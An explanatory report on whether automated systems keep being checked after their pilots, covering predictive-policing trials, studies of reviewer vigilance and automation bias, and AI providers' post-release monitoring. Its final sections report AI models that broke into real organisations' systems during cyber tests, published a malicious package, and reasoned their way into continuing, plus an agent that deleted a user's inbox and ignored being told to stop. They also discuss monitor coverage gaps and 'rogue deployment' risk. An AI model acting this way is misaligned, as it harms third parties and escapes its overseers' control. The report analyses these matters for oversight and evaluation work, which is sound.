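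The estimated reduction per 1,000 minutes of patrol was 0.98 crimes with the software and 0.47 with the analyst. If the two estimates are independent, the difference of 0.51 has a standard error of about 0.67. It could easily have arisen by chance, so the results do not establish that the software's patrols prevented more crime than the analyst's.

Using patrol minutes is also a problem because officers went to the squares when they had time, even though the trial assigned the maps at random. They would have had less time on days with many burglaries, so days with little patrolling would tend to have more crime even if the patrols prevented nothing.

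A simpler comparison avoids this problem by counting all crimes on days with each map. The accuracy tables in the preprint by Mohler and colleagues give these totals. In the Foothill division there were 346 crimes on 62 days with the software's map and 347 on 62 days with the analyst's. In Southwest the totals were 981 and 986, on 117 days each. In North Hollywood the daily averages were 8.7 and 8.9. Overall, crime was about 1% lower on the software's days, but chance alone could produce a gap of about 6% in either direction. If patrols on one day also deterred crime on the next, this comparison would understate the software's benefit.

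Researchers without a stake in the software later ran a larger experiment in Philadelphia. In *The Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups of five. In the first group, officers heard at roll call where the forecast squares were and went there when they could. The second group also dedicated a marked car to the squares, the third used an unmarked car, and the fourth policed as usual without the forecasts.

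Marked cars reduced property crime in and around the squares by an estimated 31%, but the result was not statistically significant. The squares were so small that the reduction amounted to three fewer crimes in an average district over three months. Ratcliffe and colleagues estimated that a marked car in each of the city's 21 districts for eight hours a day would prevent 256 property crimes a year, or one for roughly every 240 hours of patrol. Telling officers about the squares at roll call, without dedicating a car to them, brought no benefit, and none of the methods reduced violent crime.

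### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

In 2013, Chicago's police piloted the first version of the Strategic Subject List, which used records of who had been arrested together to identify 426 people at the highest estimated risk of involvement in gun violence. Headquarters sent the names to district commanders and left them to decide what to do.

*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), a RAND evaluation of the pilot, compared people on the list with people who had similar records but were not on it. Those on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The evaluators suggested that some officers had used the list to find suspects for shootings that had already happened. The two groups may have differed in ways their records did not show, so the finding about arrests is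 weaker than one from a randomised trial.

When the evaluation appeared, the police replied that they were already using version 5. A result for one model may not apply to a later one with different inputs, but that was a reason to test version 5. Chicago's Office of Inspector General found in its *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) that neither the police nor RAND had evaluated versions 2 to 5. The department had received US$3.8 million in federal grants to develop the models, and the terms of one extension called for an evaluation of versions 5 and 6.

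By July 2018, the program had scored 399,412 people, more than 900 times as many as in the pilot. Anyone police had arrested in the four years before the calculation received a score, even for a minor offence, but someone who had been shot and never arrested did not. The police explained that their records had a unique identifier for people with an arrest but not for victims. As a result, a program intended partly to protect likely victims left out some of the people with the clearest history of danger.

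The scores also went out of date. The Illinois Institute of Technology, which built the models, calculated the scores in August 2016, and the police did not replace them until January 2019. Each score estimated risk over the next 18 months, so for almost a year officers could see forecasts that had already expired. A person first arrested in September 2016 had no score, and someone who had stayed out of trouble since the calculation kept an old one. The inspector general also found criminal activity recorded after a person's date of death, but these errors affected only a small percentage of people.

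Training had fallen behind too. The only training material for commanders described version 3, and two commanders knew of no formal training. One district commander estimated that 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, but in the version 5 data, 16% were listed as confirmed gang members. Any sworn officer could look up a score, and nobody monitored how officers used them. Senior technical staff said no outside agency had access, but the sheriff's office did, and police sometimes sent scores to prosecutors.

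The department's written orders treated a score as one of several reasons to refer someone to a programme that offered social services. But under the same programme, that person could face harsher charges if police arrested them again. Because the models counted arrests without checking for convictions, an arrest that led to no charge could contribute to harsher charges later.

The last federal grant ended on 30 September 2019, and the police stopped using the models on 1 November. In January they still had no plan for running them without the grant, and by August they had not obtained the model from the institute. The inspector general was already reviewing the program, so the loss of money may not have been the only reason for stopping. But the department would have needed its own copy of the model to continue.

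### Why Los Angeles could not tell whether its programmes worked

Los Angeles made PredPol available throughout the city after the trial. It started LASER in its Newton area in September 2011 and from 2015 extended it in stages to 16 of its 21 areas. A consultancy that had helped design LASER reported that homicides in Newton fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012, and that violent crime fell significantly there but not in 18 other areas. When the city's police commission asked for a review in 2018, the inspector general knew of no later study of LASER in Newton or anywhere else.

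The department collected a great deal of data. Its dashboards showed crime in each target area next to the hours that patrol cars had spent there, which the police called "dosage". The total for LASER's target zones in 2018 was 138,498 hours, 51% of which came from unoccupied parked cars. The system recorded 147 hours a day in the Hollenbeck area, equivalent to six cars standing in the zones around the clock, because one zone included a police building. The department replied that even an empty police car can deter crime. That may be true on a shopping street, but it is a poor reason to count cars parked at a police station as patrols.

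The figures for PredPol were no better, because the two systems measuring the same patrols disagreed. For 2018, one recorded 3,877 hours in the Devonshire area and the other 901. In Harbor, they recorded 9 and 373 hours, respectively. One system depended on officers remembering to log in and out of a marked square, while the other tracked cars automatically and counted even those that only drove past. In January 2019, the automatic system recorded 24,247 visits, about 74% of which lasted less than a minute.

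The average visit that month lasted about three minutes, compared with 20 minutes for the average stop in the 2011–2013 trial. Officers may have begun taking the forecasts less seriously after the trial, but the comparison does not prove it, because the trial relied on officers' own log entries and would have missed most drive-bys.

LASER's database of people held 637 names but no dates for when someone joined or left the active list, so nobody could compare a person's conduct before and after being listed. It recorded arrests and stops but not whether LASER had prompted them. The selection of people was also inconsistent. Of the eight areas that the inspector general visited, two did not use the points system and two did nothing to follow up the people they had listed. Across the city, 112 people in the database had no points.

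The department said it had offered the programmes as a set of tools, which areas had adapted to their own needs. The inspector general accepted that some of these adaptations might be improvements. But if one area used LASER against burglary and another used it against shootings, a citywide figure for violent crime could not show whether either had succeeded.

Without a fair comparison, even perfect records of patrol hours could not have shown whether LASER reduced crime. Between 2017 and 2018, violent crime fell by 5% inside LASER's zones and by 4% elsewhere in the same areas. The zones did better than their surroundings in seven areas and the same or worse in six. The police had chosen the zones because they had a lot of gun crime, and crime often falls without intervention in places where it has been unusually high. The department also introduced LASER first in areas where violent crime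 had been high the year before. If it had chosen the order of expansion at random, the areas still waiting would have been a fair comparison group.

A valid test of PredPol would have been easier in routine use than during the trial. Each morning, the department could have chosen at random, for each of the 21 areas, whether officers received the map. If each area had about eight relevant crimes a day, as in the trial, and the map reduced them by 5%, the test would need about 6,300 crimes in each group by a standard calculation (two-sided 5% test, 80% power). The 21 areas would record that many in about 11 weeks. Real crime counts vary more than the calculation assumes, so the test might take several months, but the department had been using the software for more than seven years. The department would also have needed to keep police stations out of the marked squares and record which visits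 the map had prompted.

Critics also argued that PredPol sent more police to minority neighbourhoods. According to the inspector general, a second study of the PredPol trial found no significant difference in the proportion of minority people arrested when officers used the software's map. The study covered only the trial, so it could not rule out a different pattern in later use. The inspector general also found that most people listed under LASER had few if any contacts with police, and that officers often looked for them without success.

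The audit changed police practice. Police Magazine (2019) reported in April that the police chief, Michel Moore, planned to scrap the programme that listed individuals. In October the department announced changes to PredPol. According to GovTech, Moore told the police commission that the city still needed location-based strategies, and rejected the claim that they unfairly targeted Latino and Black neighbourhoods. The department stopped using PredPol in April 2020, and Moore gave the cost of the pandemic as the reason.

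### The Dutch Crime Anticipation System

The Dutch police developed their own forecasting system, the Crime Anticipation System, in Amsterdam. It divides the map into 125-metre squares and marks those with the highest risk of crimes such as burglary. The police then piloted it in several other places, and a 2017 evaluation by researchers at the Dutch police academy did not establish a reduction in burglary. The police began introducing the system nationally the same year.

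In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that government bodies were using. Six failed to meet the court's basic requirements, including the Crime Anticipation System, which the police had not checked for bias. A forecast of where crime will occur can direct more patrols to one ethnic group's neighbourhoods even if it names no one, so it needs a bias check as much as a benefits model does.

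### Bans and later plans

Some governments have banned some forms of predictive policing rather than rely on better monitoring. Santa Cruz, California, an early user of PredPol, banned predictive policing in June 2020. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. The prohibition does not generally cover forecasts about places, so it would not by itself rule out a system like PredPol.

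PredPol's developer, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023, but in 2025 the British government announced plans for an AI map showing where crime was likely to occur, which it aimed to have working by 2030. The earlier trials suggest that such a map should be tested as part of a patrol programme, because software can forecast crime more accurately than an analyst without measurably affecting it.

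### Which checks ended after the trials

Chicago comes closest to a check that ended with the pilot. RAND evaluated the first version, and the inspector general found that nobody evaluated the next four. However, it was evaluation that stopped, and there is no sign that the police had monitored the list continuously even in 2013. The first evaluation also belongs under the third outcome, since it found no protective effect and the police kept going with a newer model. Nobody set up controls on how officers used the scores.

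In Los Angeles, the randomized comparison of PredPol's map with an analyst's ended with the trial. Measurement of patrol hours continued for years, but it was not an adequate replacement because it could not detect whether the software had failed. LASER's first site was evaluated, but no evaluation of its expansion is known, and its list of people never had the records needed for a proper check. The inspector general's separate audit came late but led to changes.

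The Dutch system fits the third outcome in terms of its effect on crime, because it went into national use even though an evaluation had established no benefit. Its lack of a check for bias fits the second. Shreveport fits none of the four, because its evaluation covered only the trial. Officers' use of the system there fell by two-thirds within months, even with evaluators present, so an agency that monitors only the accuracy of its forecasts could miss that hardly anyone is acting on them.

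## Experiments on people who check automated decisions

Chicago's commanders and the Dutch caseworkers could, in principle, disagree with the software. Agencies often rely on such human review after a pilot's other checks have ended. But a reviewer may be less careful with the ten-thousandth case than with the first hundred. Psychologists have studied three possible reasons: attention fades during a long watch, people miss things that rarely appear, and they accept a machine's advice too readily.

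### Attention during a long watch

In the 1940s Norman Mackworth asked Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. They missed more of these double jumps after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research on this decline in detection.

In *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, Karimi-Rouzbahani, Woolgar and Rich (2021) separated the effect of waiting for rare events from ordinary tiredness. They had 21 students watch dots move towards an object on a screen and press a key whenever a dot failed to turn away. Each student spent about half an hour on a version in which half of the relevant dots needed a response, and another half hour on one in which only 6% did. The share of targets missed fell from 29% to about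 17% when targets were frequent, but rose from 40% to 76% when they were rare. The 76% figure is rough, because each student saw only two rare targets per two-minute block, but the gap between the two versions was clear from the fourth block onwards.

Professionals doing their normal work show much less decline. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed how 360 experts read the mammograms of 1.07 million women in England. The experts set their own pace and chose when to take breaks. Between the first woman after a break and the 200th, their reading time fell from 74 seconds per woman to 55, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. There was no detectable fall in the cancers they found, but a modest one is still possible, because the margin of error over 200 women runs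 from a drop of about a fifth in the odds of detection to a slight rise.

The contrast may arise because Mackworth's observers had to catch a brief signal, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the expert moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. A benefits file does too. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier studies of real work. Wartime radar operators' performance declined after 30 to 45 minutes, and Norwegian mammogram readers found about 5% fewer cancers after 100 cases, but a later radar study and one of airport baggage screeners found no decline. An officer reading files at their own pace therefore probably loses less accuracy over a morning than someone watching a live display for a fault.

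### When errors are rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search artificial baggage images for targets. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% of the images did.

Many researchers have since replicated the effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People could tell targets from other items about equally well whether targets were rare or common, but they wanted more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The average effect is probably somewhat exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a common sign that weak results went unpublished. The effect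 was larger when participants were told after every image whether they had been right, feedback that office reviewers seldom get.

The effect also appears in clinics. In *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested experts on the same mammograms in two settings. The experts missed 30% of the cancers in their clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% when cancers were common. Since the cases were the same, their difficulty cannot explain the gap.

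Detection can fall much further when a target almost never appears. In a large dataset from a game, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Mind-wandering may be part of the reason. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) traced most of the misses to it in an experiment with 60 people, reported in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

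A pilot can therefore overstate how well reviewers will do later. Suppose an agency tests its officers on files, half of which contain a known error, and they miss 7% of the errors. In routine use, the system makes 20,000 decisions a week and gets 1% of them wrong. The manager expects the officers to miss 14 of the 200 errors, but at the rate Wolfe and colleagues found for rare targets, they would miss 60, even if they worked just as carefully as before.

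### Accepting the machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They believed the suggested rating shown with each image came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made it up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

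| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of each gap comes from the help that correct suggestions gave, so the table does not show how much worse the radiologists did than they would have alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, and wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without advice.

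People who know the work and care about the result seem to resist automation bias better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four that did not used experts on tasks that suited their expertise. Five of the nine that did used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as judging whether an offender would reoffend.

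### People reviewing current AI models

Doctors sometimes make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, those with access to a large language model scored 76% on written cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group without access, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. A later randomised trial found that GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

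*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real consultations. Researchers tried to distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. They did hardly better than chance, so the doctors were probably not copying the chatbot's output wholesale. The test did not show whether doctors caught the chatbot's mistakes.

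Other experiments concern AI agents, which take actions such as sending messages or running commands. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject every action still allowed 40% of the overreaching ones, and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

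Some of these approvals may have been deliberate. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant telephone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Without that action, the share falls to 32%, but it still includes approvals to read private messages and permanently delete a file.

The AI company Anthropic ran a larger test with Claude Code, its agent for programmers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Partway through a coding session, each of 1,053 paid testers saw a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

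Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome, because it used these results to justify replacing the requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had little to lose. But even if programmers were three times as careful with their own code, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands. The decline within sessions is less certain, because Anthropic did not report whether it randomized when the command appeared.

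### Whether experienced users stop looking

In normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests. A perfectly attentive user would do the same if 3% of the requests were bad, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. How people's habits change with experience is a better question.

In February 2026, Anthropic measured how often users let an AI agent work without any approvals. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users.

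Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which beginners approve each step while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also concludes that oversight changes form rather than disappearing. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, offers some support. Each instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice, and experts' sessions succeeded more often. Giving the agent more freedom can therefore go together with competence. However, "expert" here meant someone who knew the subject of the task, not necessarily an experienced user of the tool.

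The figures also have less flattering possible explanations. People who were trusting from the start may be more likely to reach 750 sessions. Part of the change may also come from users adjusting the settings to their taste, since the product originally required approval for every action. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints this caveat from Anthropic's report. Most importantly, a count of interruptions does not measure how many harmful actions users let through. Planting the same dangerous command in the sessions of new and experienced users would show which group catches it more often.

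Stepping in later also works only if the harm is slow or reversible. In a case Yan recounts, a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

Many users now have fewer actions to approve. By June 2026, about half of active Claude Code command-line users had written standing rules that let some commands run without approval. In August, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, though the company still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

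### From laboratory sessions to years in an office

Laboratory studies of attention usually last 30 to 60 minutes and use dull tasks, and *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* questions how far their results apply to offices. None of the experiments described here followed the same reviewers for years. A decline in attention over half an hour is not evidence that it will keep declining over five years, because people rest between workdays.

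The effect of rarity is more likely to persist, because errors stay rare from one day to the next. The effect also depends on which cases reach the reviewer. Someone who approves the output of an accurate system rarely sees an error. Dutch caseworkers, by contrast, reduced or stopped most of the claims that the model sent them, which may have made them quicker to find fault.

Automation bias could grow or shrink over the years. Officers may learn where a system tends to fail, but only if they hear about its mistakes, and an officer who wrongly approves a payment usually doesn't find out. Officers also work under pressures that most experiments leave out, such as speed targets. All of these studies test whether people notice errors they could recognise. Greater alertness would not have helped the officers in the Robodebt pilot, because they applied the faulty rule themselves.

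### Remedies for reviewers

Airports already test screeners by adding fake weapons to scanned images of real bags and telling the screeners afterwards. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this method on 102 students searching for a letter T among Ls. Adding 50 planted targets to 250 ordinary images, with feedback after each planted one, helped the students find more of the rare real targets without more false alarms. In a follow-up with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. An agency that plants only files with arithmetic mistakes should therefore not expect its officers to get better at spotting a wrongly applied rule.

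*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better than having two people screen each case. But planted cases let an agency measure how often its reviewers catch errors. If officers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, the agency knows that they catch roughly 61% to 79% of errors of that kind, which it cannot learn from the number of files they approve.

Rest and rotation help most with live watching. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to concentrate had no effect. But airport screeners who could work for up to an hour detected as many fake threats as those who stopped after 20 minutes. In a randomised trial in the English screening programme, the two experts read each batch in opposite orders so that they would not both be tired for the same cases, but this made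 no difference. These studies concern breaks within a shift, so they don't show whether an agency should move reviewers to other work every few months.

Asking people to set rules in advance worked badly in Yan's experiment. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved most of the excessive actions when asked, and 60% of these went ahead. Yan added people to this group after random assignment ended, so the comparison with the other groups is not fully randomised.

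Reviewing an agent's plan before it starts is more promising than approving individual requests, because people make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. They may be reading plans more carefully, or plans may give them more to disagree with. *Waypoint* (2026) warns that approval does not show how carefully someone has read a plan. Some participants in its research assumed the agent would follow the plan, and they checked the resulting code less.

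Another proposal is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 doctors diagnosed 40 cases, then diagnosed them again after seeing a model's answers. No group saw the model's answers first, so the study cannot show whether the order matters, and a second look alone might have improved the diagnoses. An agency could test whether the order matters by hiding the system's recommendation on a random half of its files until the officer has entered a decision, then comparing how many planted errors officers catch in each half.

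## Monitoring of AI models after release

A person who approves an AI agent's actions sees one session at a time, while the company that provides the model can search millions and may notice a pattern that no single user would. But the company sees only what passes through its own computers, and its staff can read very little of that.

### How a provider watches a model in use

A hypothetical provider's model answers 100 million requests a day. Some come from people using its chatbot and others from companies that have built the model into their own products. The provider logs the text of each request and response, and any action the model takes, such as running a command. The logs don't show what happens next. If the model gives a benefits officer a wrong summary of a file, the provider has the summary, but only the agency can learn that the claimant lost a payment.

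Since nobody can read 100 million requests, the provider runs classifiers, programs that score each request or answer for signs of a particular problem. Some work in real time and can block an answer before the user receives it. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's generally released models have such classifiers against prohibited cyber activity, such as writing malware. Other classifiers search stored logs later, a practice engineers call offline monitoring.

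When harm is rare, even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a model receives 100 million requests a day, and one in 100,000, or 1,000 a day, is seriously harmful. A classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests would produce 900 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones. A slower second classifier might remove 98% of the false flags and 10% of the correct ones, leaving about 2,800 flags, of which 810 are correct. If each flag takes five minutes to read, about 30 people could read them all in a working day. The two classifiers would together miss 190 harmful requests a day, and staff could not detect these by reading the remaining flags.

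People can read a random sample of all requests to find what the classifiers miss, but a sample of 1,000 would have only a 1% chance of including one of these harmful requests. Reading is also slow when the model works as an agent, because a single session can last many hours.

User reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to search for. However, the user may be the one causing the harm, and the victim may not know that an AI model was involved. When Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests in 2026, neither of the two that the company managed to reach had noticed, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

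When a flag or a report looks serious, investigators read the whole session, check the account's other activity and search for the same pattern elsewhere. Anthropic has a dedicated team for investigating actual misuse, and its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the team's work on a spying operation. Such a team sees only its own company's part of the evidence, so if attackers use models from three providers, each provider has about a third of it.

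The provider can then suspend the account, tighten a classifier or withdraw the model. Withdrawal stops further harm through the provider's own service, but it disables every product deployers have built on the model. A provider with thousands of business customers therefore has a strong incentive to look for a narrower remedy, even when it isn't sure the remedy will work.

### Deleted logs and downloaded models

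Most of these steps depend on logs, and providers have good reasons not to keep all of them. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and companies send them confidential plans. Providers therefore restrict which staff can read conversations, delete many logs after a set period, and agree with some business customers not to store their requests. A real-time classifier can still work under such an agreement, because it needs the text only for a moment. But if investigators later learn of a fault that the classifier was not designed to detect, they cannot search past requests for it.

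If a provider deletes logs after 30 days and a fault that began in January is discovered in August, investigators can see that the fault was present in July, but not when it started or whom it affected in the spring. In 2026, Anthropic found a January incident in August because it still had the records of its own tests. Statistics that a provider keeps after deleting the text, such as the weekly number of flags, might show that something changed in March, but not what changed.

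A provider can monitor almost none of a model's use once it lets people download the weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model without contacting the provider. The provider gets no logs, has no account to suspend and cannot recall the copies. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Users can also train their copies further, so the provider's test results may no longer apply to the model people are using.

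Deployers can still do some monitoring themselves. A hospital that runs a downloaded model can log every request and compare the answers with what happened to its patients, which a distant provider could not do. A cloud company can watch the customers who run the model on its machines. But nobody can count errors across all copies, and a person who runs a copy to do harm won't monitor it. Downloadable models make repeated testing easier for outside researchers, who can go back to exactly the same version years later.

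### Effort before and after a launch

Before a launch, staff and outside evaluators work to a deadline, as a project team does in a pilot. The provider usually publishes the test results in a system card, a document on the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. After release, only an incident or a new launch brings as many people together to examine the model.

Even so, the examination before a launch can be brief. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on its tests of Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. METR called the evaluation preliminary and used 38 of its hardest software tasks, which it described as a minimal set. The model did too well on these tasks for METR to establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several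 weeks, based partly on the trend in earlier models and on a little extra information from Anthropic.

Documents that cover a period of use show more clearly what happens after a launch. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has an appendix on how the company monitors its own staff's use of its models. This internal use matters because a company may work with a model for months before releasing it, or never release it. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers for known chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists another disclosure, an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

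The classifier gap shows that a provider can have a check in place for most of a year without confirming that it covers everything it should. Neither disclosure establishes that Anthropic monitored something closely at first and later stopped.

METR estimated that about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal AI agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, counting models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). That left about 6% to 25% outside the system. The estimate covers only OpenAI's own use of its agents, not customers' use. Without an earlier estimate, it is unclear whether coverage was rising or falling. OpenAI says it has since repaired the faults METR found in its production safeguards, but METR has not checked the repairs.

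METR has moved away from assessing individual models at their public release. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes periodic assessment of a whole company as more promising. METR had already tried this in a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covering 16 February to 16 March 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. Repeating the assessment at fixed intervals would show whether each company's monitoring was keeping up with its use of agents, which a single assessment cannot do.

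### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in its previous report. Misalignment here means that a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend and would not want. METR assessed that rating in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

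Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the company's safeguards or its alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

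Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR based its review solely on Anthropic's internal report, without testing the monitors themselves, and described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. According to METR, Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments and kept all their conclusions.

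Anthropic's own argument also put limited weight on catching a misaligned model. Its report judged it "very unlikely" that a model had severe, pervasive misalignment without the company's knowledge, but if one did, catastrophic harm was only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Anthropic listed among the report's limitations that its models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believed. METR and Anthropic agreed on the rating but differed over how well the evidence supported it. Later in August, Anthropic said that, after the period the report covered, it had extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

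If the risk is low mainly because models are not capable enough, that may not hold for the next few models. Even METR's hardest tasks could not establish the upper limit of Mythos 5's capabilities, and Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had become too easy to distinguish between strong models. When tests can no longer show that a model is too weak to do great damage, the case for safety must rely more on alignment and monitoring, where METR found the evidence less convincing.

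*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies' safety claims are too general to verify or disprove. Anthropic's withheld examples illustrate this problem. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their underlying evidence as possible so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Full publication could help people misuse a model, however, and she accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. Cotra does this kind of work herself and contributed to METR's investigation of an incident at OpenAI.

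### Four incidents found weeks or months later

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. The model was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up, which an outside partner had built, left the connection open.

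| Model | What it did | How and when Anthropic found out |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | While collecting files for METR in August, six to eight months after the incident in January |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, in four separate runs | In a special review on 24 July, less than four months afterwards |
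| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed | In the same review, less than four months afterwards |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real | In the same review, less than four months afterwards |

Anthropic's routine checks had not found any of these. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its test runs on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and identified the first three incidents the next day. The earliest of them dated from April. The search took about a day, so the delay was mostly due to nobody having looked earlier.

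Until then, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but had generally run automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of the records. The three incidents involved six runs. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of those six.

The July search, which relied on an AI agent, missed a set of test runs that had also been connected to the internet and that contained the January incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring but far from conclusive, because a search that detected only half of such incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four. Staff also knew what these four looked like when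 they designed the wider search.

Anthropic changed its explanation as it learned more. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had been told there was no internet. According to a list of criticisms reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the company made a similar argument in a letter to Congress and later walked it back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

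By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models had shown two forms of misalignment: they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they kept pursuing the task when doing so could cause harm. In one experiment, separate copies of Mythos 5 reviewed the computer outputs from the incident one at a time and judged 79% of them to be probable signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

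The company still considered these behaviours unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to carry out a cyberattack. It found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned task. It acknowledged that its checks before release had not indicated misalignment this severe.

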